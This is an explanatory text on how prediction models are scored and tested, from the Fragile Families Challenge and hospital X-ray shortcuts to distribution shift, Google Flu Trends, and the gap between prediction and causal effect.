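In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) showed how much such choices matter. They studied how far posts spread on Twitter, using all posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites. They used one simple model throughout, which predicted a post's spread from the average past success of its author. They varied the task (predicting the size of the spread or whether it would pass a threshold), the threshold, the rule for leaving out unpopular posts, and the score.

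None of these designs was wrong, but they led to opposite conclusions. A researcher who calculated AUC on a subset of the posts could call the predictions "extremely accurate", while one who calculated R² on all the data would report that 60% of the variance remained unexplained. Hofman and colleagues recommend AUC when the aim is to tell apart two classes of equal size, and R² or root mean squared error when the size of the spread matters. They also want researchers to report several scores and every design choice, so that nobody can report only the most flattering result.

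A small change in the prediction task can also change which question a study answers. Some researchers watch a post spread for a while before predicting its final reach, which makes the predictions much more accurate. This helps detect popular posts early, but it no longer shows which features made them popular. The same issue arises when predicting the final price of an eBay auction from the bids halfway through.

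### What to compare a score with

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score of a simple alternative. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who were at their most-visited location 70% of the time. A model that predicts people's locations with 72% accuracy would be hardly better than always guessing the most-visited one. For outcomes that change slowly, the previous value is a good baseline. In one of the corrected civil-war studies, it narrowly beat boosted trees. If a hospital already uses a simple risk index or relies on its nurses' judgement, that should be the baseline for a new model.

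Hofman and colleagues also want to know the best possible score. They imagine one world where success depends almost entirely on skill and another where it depends almost entirely on luck. In the second, even a perfect model would do little better than predicting average success for everyone. The best possible score is usually unknown, but a model far below it may need better data or methods, while one already close to it can't improve much.

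### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) asked how accurately anyone could predict what would happen to a group of American children and their families. They used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows thousands of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. More than 750 published articles had used the data.

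When the Challenge began, the study had collected data at age 15 but not yet released them to outside researchers, so the organisers could keep some of the outcomes secret. They chose six:

- the child's grade point average (GPA)
- the child's grit, or perseverance, from four survey questions
- the household's material hardship, from 11 questions on problems such as going hungry
- whether the household had been evicted
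- whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

Every team received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, from birth to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half the families. The organisers used an eighth of the families for a public leaderboard and kept three eighths for the final test. The task was easier than a real forecast, because someone making predictions about nine-year-olds would not yet have age-15 outcomes for other children born at the same time.

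The final score was mean squared error, rescaled as

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where both sums run over the held-out families, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. This score has a baseline built in. It is 0 for predicting the training average for everyone, 1 for perfect predictions, and negative for anything worse than the average.

The organisers received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. On a GPA scale from 1 to 4, an R² of 0.19 means the root mean squared error fell from about 0.65 to 0.59. Some submissions fitted the training data almost perfectly but had an R² near zero on the held-out families. The best scores are biased upwards because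 the organisers picked the winners on the same held-out data, but Salganik and colleagues think the bias is small.

They also fitted a simpler baseline, a linear or logistic regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome at age 9, or a similar measure. This regression beat many of the submissions, and the best were only slightly better than it. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that both results were a surprise, and that it was still hard to imagine so much data adding so little.

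The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not improve accuracy much. All the teams predicted most families well and the same few badly. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, Garip (2020) suggests that the surveys may have missed something essential about those few. For the yes-or-no outcomes, the pattern is weak evidence of this, because the errors would be concentrated in a few families even if nothing distinguished them beforehand. About 6% of families were evicted, so a forecaster who gave every family a 6% risk would have a squared error of 0.88 for each evicted family and 0.004 for each of the rest.

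### Why the predictions were poor

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing mostly children whose GPAs were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²].

The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people with identical recorded inputs. The second, learning error, is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for such people. It combines the squared bias and the variance from the earlier decomposition.

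The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. First, some important events happened after age 9. One girl, called Bella in the study, lost her father, and her mother became depressed. Bella's GPA was 1.50, while the model predicted 3.06. Second, the surveys missed some earlier circumstances. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school, and her GPA was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Third, the surveys measured some things too coarsely. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest available answer, but the interview revealed physical fights and calls to the police. Her GPA was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

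These stories are plausible, but they can't show how much each source contributes. An interviewer can probably find an unusual event in most people's childhoods, and many children who lose a parent keep up their grades. Lundberg and colleagues reduced the risk of reading too much into the stories by including some well-predicted children and using a lead interviewer who didn't know the child's GPA.

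*Why life outcomes are hard to predict* offers a more general explanation, which is that people and their circumstances both keep changing and affect each other in complex ways. McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables.

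Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable when it is only hard to predict from the available data. Better models and better measurements of the inputs and the outcome could all reduce the error. Nobody can measure how much error would remain after every such improvement, so nobody knows how close current models are to the limit. The dispute is partly about words, because Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a chosen set of inputs and agree that different inputs would change it. But Yan and Rahal's objection is a reason not to treat an R² of 0.19 as a fact about childhood in general.

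### Whether the sample was too small

Garip also argues that the data may have been too limited to show the strengths of machine learning. Half of the 4,242 families were in the training data, and only 1,165 of those had a recorded GPA. By the earlier formula for linear regression, estimating the coefficients from 1,165 families would raise the expected error by 0.3% of the noise variance for four inputs, 9% for 100 and 75% for 500. Penalties reduce this increase, but a model with many inputs still has to learn a lot from them to beat the four-variable regression.

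Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a linear model with 1,000 inputs and all their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters. Adding families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. Salganik doubted that a 13,001st variable would make a big difference, but was unsure what would happen with vastly more families.

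The gain over the baseline may therefore be small because the other variables contain little extra information, or because there were too few families to extract it. The winning scores in the Challenge give a lower limit on how predictable these outcomes are, but not an upper limit. To investigate, researchers could refit the best models to a quarter and then half of the training families. If accuracy was still rising at the full sample size, more families would probably help.

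A model with a low R² can still be useful for some decisions. In the home-visit example, model A's Brier score of 0.150, compared with 0.160 for the overall rate, amounts to an R² of 0.06, yet using the model raised the hospital's savings from $10,000 to $15,000. But a child-protection agency deciding whether to investigate a particular family could do serious harm with predictions that weak. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the decision, whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether any improvement justifies the cost of building and checking the complex model.

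## Testing a model on new places, times and populations

The winning R² of 0.19 for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge is an estimate for children born in large American cities around 2000, and the figure for children born in villages, or in 2020, could be quite different. Cross-validation divides one sample at random, so the held-out cases come from the same places and years as the training cases, and the same people measured them with the same instruments. Even a flawless analysis, with no overfitting or leakage, estimates the error only on more cases from that population. Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied the training data and the one the model is used on.

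### What can change, and what can be repaired

The probability of seeing a patient with inputs x and outcome y is P(x) × P(y | x), so a new hospital can differ in its mix of patients, in the risk for a given kind of patient, or in both.

If two hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, a model that gives every kind of patient the right risk at the first will also do so at the second, but its average error may change. Suppose its squared error is 0.06 for patients under 65 and 0.14 for older ones. If 80% of patients are under 65 at the first hospital and only 30% at the second, the average error is 0.076 at the first and 0.116 at the second. An analyst can calculate the second average without any outcomes from the second hospital by weighting the first hospital's held-out patients by P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is 0.375 for the younger patients and 3.5 for the older ones. Weighting makes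 the estimate less precise, because 1,000 patients weighted like this provide about as much information as 390 unweighted ones. Weighting the training data can also help if the equation is too simple to fit both age groups well. Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of patients who are missing from the first hospital's data.

A more uniform mix of patients can also lower the AUC, because similar patients are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials. The median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the trial figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall occurred because the trial patients were more alike.

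Now suppose that the outcome becomes more common, but patients who return to hospital look like those who returned before, and likewise for patients who don't return. By Bayes' theorem, every patient's odds change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the old frequency of the outcome and π′ the new one. If readmissions rise from 9% to 18%, the factor is 2.22, and a predicted risk of 20% becomes 36%. In a logistic regression this only changes the constant b₀. The correction would be wrong if readmissions had risen because patients were older and the model already included age, since it would then count age twice.

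The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, because of a new treatment, for example, or because staff record an input differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumours in which the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about the definition. Inputs alone can't tell an analyst how the relation has changed, so a repair requires new outcomes. The simplest is recalibration, which fits two parameters to them:

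log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the model's prediction.

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. A model for deaths from covid-19 had an average b of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, so its predictions were much too extreme. Recalibration with a positive b keeps patients in the same order, so the analyst has to refit the model if long-stay patients used to return more often than others and now return less often.

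Several of these changes can happen at once. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because patients were getting older, but actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Multiplying every predicted risk by 4.1/5.6 would have corrected the average at the start, but by the end the adjusted model would have predicted twice as many deaths as occurred. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

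### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

Some relations exist only in the combination of hospitals that supplied the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept each patient's X-rays on one side of the split and used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana as an external test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The network trained on both hospitals had these results:

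| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test, because more than 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about a fifth of those without. A second network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of X-rays from either place. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

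The network did no better within either of its own hospitals than in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show a loss of skill there. The combined score was high because the network could raise it by telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them.

A second experiment is better evidence that this also harms predictions elsewhere. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the combined AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% intervals for its two AUCs overlap.

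Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model relies on something that predicts the outcome in the training data but has little to do with its intended task. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on factors such as scanner model and order priority, it fell to 0.52.

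Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network could tell their X-rays apart perfectly. Testing at another hospital wouldn't reveal some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tubes and do well wherever doctors use them, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

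### Google Flu Trends

The relationships a model relies on can also change while it is in use. In 2009, Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described a system that estimated flu levels from web searches. The CDC's figures, based on visits to doctors, took a week or two to appear. The team compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. They then tested the model on data from later weeks, in 2007 and 2008, that they had not used to build it. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures across nine regions.

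The system underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. In 2014 David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *Science* that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Early in 2013 the system estimated a share of visits for flu-like illness more than twice as high as the CDC's figure. A simple projection from CDC figures that were several weeks old did better, and combining that projection with Google's estimates did better still. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

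Lazer and colleagues suggested two causes. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches would match the flu season by chance or because they were popular in winter. The original team had already removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason. Google had also changed its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, so the same amount of illness could produce more flu searches. Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed. The 2009 test was sound and used later data, but it covered only one ordinary winter, shortly before Google changed its search engine.

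### Schizophrenia treatment in new trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data on 1,513 patients with schizophrenia from five trials to predict whose symptoms would be in remission after four weeks on an antipsychotic drug. They fitted an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, to 217 inputs. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

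| Tested on | Average balanced accuracy | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| The same trial, by cross-validation | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Each trial in turn, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The abstract reports that the models had "high accuracy" within their own trial, but that accuracy was measured on the training data. The relevant drop is from the cross-validated 0.60 to 0.54. Even the 0.60 is probably too high, because Chekroud and colleagues used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 penalty settings.

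Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials may have differed too much in their patients or procedures, or may have lacked the right data. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, blame the number of inputs instead. They pooled 18 trials, including the original five, and drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so that differences between trials couldn't explain a poor result. With 33 inputs, the elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered it to 0.54, about what Chekroud and colleagues had found. An ensemble of five methods, trained on the same 33 inputs from 4,384 patients, reached 0.68 on three trials not used for training or tuning.

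The models that Chekroud and colleagues cross-validated within a trial scored 0.60, even though they had the same 217 inputs and fewer patients. This is weak evidence that the trials differed in some important way, because choosing among 400 settings inflates scores most in small samples. The 0.68 may also be slightly too favorable. Hieronymus and colleagues chose their 33 inputs partly because these had done well in earlier analyses, and all their trials tested risperidone or the closely related paliperidone.

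*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) also found that predictions can carry over from one group of patients to another. Its models used data from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62% to 69% within the two groups and 64% to 66% when models from one group were applied to the other. These figures are modest, since a model with a balanced accuracy of 65% might identify 65% of the patients who will reach remission while wrongly predicting it for 35% of those who won't.

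### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that even a model with the best possible held-out score may fail in unpredictable ways. They call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. Arbitrary details of the fitting determine which of these models the analyst gets, because the data can't.

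Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two models fit the early weeks equally well. But in the standard equations, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + log R)/R, where R = βD. This share is 30% for the first model and under 5% for the second.

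D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image-recognition networks on the same ImageNet photographs with the same settings. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. That spread is far too large to be sampling noise with 50,000 images. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Larger networks, trained first on 300 million other images, were much more accurate on the pixelated photographs (55.5%), but they also varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

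The same thing happened with ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetic patients. They performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data and less similarly on images from a new type, although this comparison used only 287 images. Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genes, each using a random selection from genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British people, and their ranking in that group had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds.

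Underspecification differs from the shortcut in the X-ray study, where recognising the hospital improved the score on the combined test, so optimising that score favoured networks that used the shortcut. When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models that score equally well on ordinary held-out data may also work well in the new setting, but analysts can't tell which ones from those scores. They can look for them with stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or images from a new camera. But if they choose a model by its stress-test score, they need another new setting to estimate its error, for the same reason that they need fresh data after tuning.

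### Testing in stages

A team with data from several hospitals can start with cross-validation, holding out each hospital in turn. The results estimate how well the model would perform at a new hospital, as long as future hospitals resemble the ones in the data. The spread across hospitals matters as much as the average. Suppose the AUCs at five large hospitals are 0.70, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.82. The mean is 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.82, but the 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital is much wider, from 0.62 to 0.90. Baygin and colleagues warn that results from only a few centres are very uncertain. This example probably understates the problem, because five hospitals that volunteer for a study are rarely a random sample.

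The team should also test the model on patients seen after the training period. This can reveal drift that a random split would hide, although the flu example shows that one later year may not be enough.

The next stage is external validation, in which researchers test the unchanged model on patients from outside the development data, usually from another place or a later period. They should check calibration as well as AUC, since calibration usually suffers more. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Since 9% of the diabetes patients were readmitted, a test of that model would need about 1,100 to 2,200 patients.

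A hospital that wants to adopt the model should then test it on its own patients. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, supplied its customers with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, and at the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Their definition of sepsis differed from Epic's, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital needs to know how well a model predicts the condition its own doctors want to catch.

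After release, the hospital keeps monitoring the model. If the model predicts an average risk of 9% for 1,000 discharges in a month, the hospital should expect 90 returns, with a standard deviation of about 9. A month with 110 returns would be a reason to look closer, and several such months would justify recalibrating. One isn't enough, because a monthly check that flags counts more than two standard deviations from the expected number will raise a false alarm about once in two years. The count is harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions, because successfully treating high-risk patients prevents some returns and makes their predicted risks look too high.

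### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two guidelines for medical prediction models, including both regressions and neural networks, include much of this. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper should report. Researchers who test a model should identify how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, and compare the distributions of the important variables. They should also say whether and how they measured variation between hospitals or countries, and describe any recalibration and the updated model's performance. TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper could follow it fully and still describe a bad study.

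*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, including whether they avoided leakage and repeated every modelling step when resampling. The reader also rates applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. Rating this separately is useful because a study can estimate a model's error without bias for a population that the reader doesn't care about. *PROBAST+AI* allows a low risk-of-bias rating without external validation if the data set was large, the researchers validated the model internally and the rest of the study was sound. A rating given on that basis is only weak evidence of how the model would do at another hospital.

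External validation is still uncommon in some fields. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) reviewed seven models that predict the outcomes of peritonitis, an abdominal infection, in dialysis patients. Only one had external validation by the review's strict definition, and nobody had tested any prospectively, on patients followed from the start of the test. *Risk prediction models for hepatic encephalopathy following TIPS* (2026) covers models that predict confusion after a procedure that reroutes blood through the liver. Twelve of its studies had only internal validation, four had some external validation, and the rest had no validation of either kind.

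### Whether a model can ever be validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model should not be called "validated" even if it passes an external test. Patients differ between places, clinicians measure things differently, and both change over time, so a single test shows only how the model performed in one setting at one time. They would find good results in dozens of recent tests across a wide range of hospitals reassuring, but these wouldn't guarantee good results in the next hospital or the next decade. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) adds that people may wrongly take "validated" as a sign that a model is approved for use in clinics.

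The argument is more persuasive as a point about what to report than as a literal claim, because taken literally it applies to almost any claim about the future, and a hospital can't wait for certainty before it uses a model. EuroSCORE's AUC would have passed the usual test throughout the decade in which the ratio of its predicted mortality to actual mortality rose from about 1.4 to 2.7. A surgeon would have learned much more from a report of where and when the model was tested, and how well calibrated it was there, than from the word "validated".

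Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require every paper about a new model to include an external validation, because researchers with several outside data sets could satisfy the requirement by publishing only the most favourable result. They would prefer fewer new models and more thorough tests of the promising ones.

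## Why accurate prediction does not identify a causal effect

A model could predict hospital readmissions well in dozens of hospitals, and its users still wouldn't know whether changing one of its inputs would keep anyone out of hospital. Tests in other hospitals compare its predictions with outcomes that occurred while doctors and patients behaved as usual. A causal effect is how much an outcome would change if somebody set a variable to a different value, and the same records of usual behaviour can be consistent with very different effects.

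### Seeing and setting

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves the rest of the process alone. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of a barometer, which predicts the weather without producing it. A storm is more likely after a low reading because low air pressure affects both. Pushing the needle down by hand intervenes on the reading but doesn't change the weather. So P(storm | reading = low) is high, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the ordinary frequency of storms. Cross-validation on ordinary records tests only predictions from readings that were observed, not set by hand.

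### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that doctors give more of a drug to sicker patients. Let U be the severity of the illness, X the dose and Y the symptoms a month later, each measured as a difference from its average. In what we can call the confounded world,

X = U + e₁ and Y = −X + 3U + e₂.

Here U has variance 1, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with variance 0.25. The term e₁ might come from doctors' habits, since some prescribe more than others for the same illness. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the dose and the symptoms. Raising the dose by 1 lowers the symptoms by 1, so the drug works.

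Suppose an analyst has records of X and Y but not U. The variance of X is 1.25 and its covariance with Y is −1.25 + 3 = 1.75, so the best prediction of Y is 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times X. The coefficient is positive because patients on higher doses were sicker to begin with and so have worse symptoms. Substituting for X gives Y = 2U − e₁ + e₂, which has variance 4.5. The prediction accounts for 1.4 × 1.75 = 2.45 of that, an R² of 0.54.

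In the unconfounded world, the drug is harmful. The dose again has variance 1.25, but doctors set it without regard to severity, and

Y = 1.4X + noise,

where the noise has variance 2.05. The variance of Y is 1.96 × 1.25 + 2.05 = 4.5, and its covariance with X is 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75, exactly as before. If all the variables are normally distributed, these numbers determine the joint distribution of X and Y, so it is identical in the two worlds. Any data set on X and Y is as likely to come from one as from the other. Cross-validation will give an R² of about 0.54 in both, however many patients there are, and a doctor who has to choose a dose will be no wiser.

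The normal distribution only makes the arithmetic easier. For any joint distribution of X and Y, we can construct an unconfounded world by drawing X from its own distribution and then Y from its distribution given X. So for every confounded world, there is an unconfounded one with the same joint distribution of X and Y.

An experiment would distinguish the confounded world from the unconfounded one. Suppose a hospital assigns doses at random, with the same variance of 1.25. In the confounded world, the dose is now unrelated to severity, and the variance of Y is 1.25 + 9 + 0.25 = 10.5. The error of the old prediction, 1.4X, is −2.4X + 3U + e₂, which has a variance of 16.45. Its R² is therefore 1 − 16.45/10.5, or about −0.57, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. In the unconfounded world, the R² would still be 0.54.

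Cross-validation on the original records would also reject the true effect. If the analyst knew that effect and predicted −X for each patient, the mean squared error would be 9.25 and the R² about −1.06. On the randomised data, cross-validation would find the right slope, since −X is the best available prediction there. The R² would still be only 0.12, because severity accounts for most of the variation in symptoms.

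### Adding variables

Adding more information about each patient usually improves the predictions, but it can move the coefficient of X in either direction, so it does not reliably solve this problem. The table shows the results in the confounded world, where the true effect is −1. The "severity test" measures U with its own independent noise of variance 0.25.

| Inputs | Coefficient of X | R² |
|---|---|---|
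| Dose only | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Dose and severity test | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dose and true severity (U) | −1.00 | 0.94 |
| Dose and doctor's habit (e₁) | 2.00 | 0.94 |

Adding the severity test removes much of the confounding, but the drug still appears harmful. Adding the doctor's habit makes the estimate worse than using the dose alone, even though R² rises from 0.54 to 0.94. The habit accounts for the part of the dose unrelated to illness, so when the regression holds the habit fixed, the remaining differences in dose come only from severity.

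The last two regressions make identical predictions for every patient. Since X = U + e₁, anybody who knows the dose and either the habit or the severity can calculate the other. The two regressions therefore get the same score on any measure of predictive accuracy, yet their coefficients for the drug have opposite signs.

Another kind of variable to avoid is a collider, which two other variables both affect. Suppose a hospital assigns doses of a drug at random, and the drug shortens hospital stays but has no effect on later symptoms. Let the dose and the patient's frailty be independent, each with variance 1. The length of stay, measured from its average, is frailty minus dose, and later symptoms are frailty plus noise with variance 1. Regressing symptoms on the dose gives the correct coefficient, 0, and an R² of 0.

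If the analyst adds the length of stay, R² rises to 0.5 and the coefficient of the dose becomes 1. Frailty equals stay plus dose, so if two patients stayed equally long, the one with the higher dose was frailer. The drug therefore looks harmful. A forecaster would still be right to include the length of stay, which the hospital knows by the time of discharge. Del Giudice mentions colliders as one reason a variable can improve a predictive model but seriously distort an explanatory one.

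Controlling for a variable on the causal path can hide some or all of the effect, which is why the eBay study left out the number of bids. If HbA1c testing prevents readmissions mostly by leading doctors to change the patient's medication, adding those changes to a regression of readmission on testing could make a useful test look worthless.

An analyst who wants to estimate a causal effect therefore has to choose variables based on how they affect one another, and most of that knowledge comes from outside the data set. For the table above, the analyst needs to know that severity affects symptoms directly and that doctors' habits affect symptoms only through the dose.

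### Reading a whole table of coefficients

Even a regression with the right variables for estimating one effect usually has the wrong ones for estimating others. In many medical papers, the second table lists the coefficients from a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of interpreting all those coefficients in the same way.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the risk of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. Age and smoking are then confounders, so the researchers fit a logistic regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age. If the regression has the right form, the coefficient of HIV is its total effect on the log odds of stroke. The coefficient of smoking is only part of smoking's effect, because it leaves out the strokes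 that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient of age also leaves out the effect age has through smoking and HIV.

Now suppose that something unmeasured affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient of HIV is still right, because adjusting for smoking and age removes all the confounding of HIV. But the coefficient of smoking is confounded, and the coefficient of age is wrong too, because the model adjusts for smoking, which is a collider between age and the unmeasured factor. Researchers can't avoid this by dropping smoking from the model, because they need to adjust for it to estimate the effect of HIV.

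According to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, an analysis of nearly three million births in California, papers still commonly present several adjusted effects from one model. In the diabetes study, the coefficient of 0.130 for each day in hospital means that each extra day is associated with about 14% higher odds of readmission. This could also be mistaken for a causal effect, but sicker patients stay longer, so discharging everyone a day earlier wouldn't necessarily reduce readmissions.

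### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two-worlds example is one case of a general result. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, divide questions into three levels. Association questions concern which things occur together, such as how often patients on a high dose have bad symptoms. Intervention questions concern the effects of an action, such as what would happen if doctors raised the dose. Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

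The causal hierarchy theorem, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), states that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of the probabilities at one level does not determine the answers to all the questions at the level above. This is because another model gives the same probabilities at the lower level but a different answer to some question at the higher one. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw a model at random from a smooth distribution. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version that uses another standard definition of a negligible set.

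The theorem also applies to experiments. Suppose that in a very large trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The trial would produce the same data whether the drug does nothing for anyone or cures half the patients and harms the other half.

Observational data can settle a causal question when combined with suitable assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe causal inference as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". In the confounded world, an analyst who measures U and assumes that nothing else confounds the dose will get the right answer. The theorem shows only that the data on X, Y and U can't supply that assumption.

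### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced a set of simple rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

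The rule was a true pattern, so it would also have appeared in any held-out sample from the same hospitals. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients die after going straight to intensive care, and 20% would die if treated at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on past patients. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, asthmatic patients will die four times as often as before.

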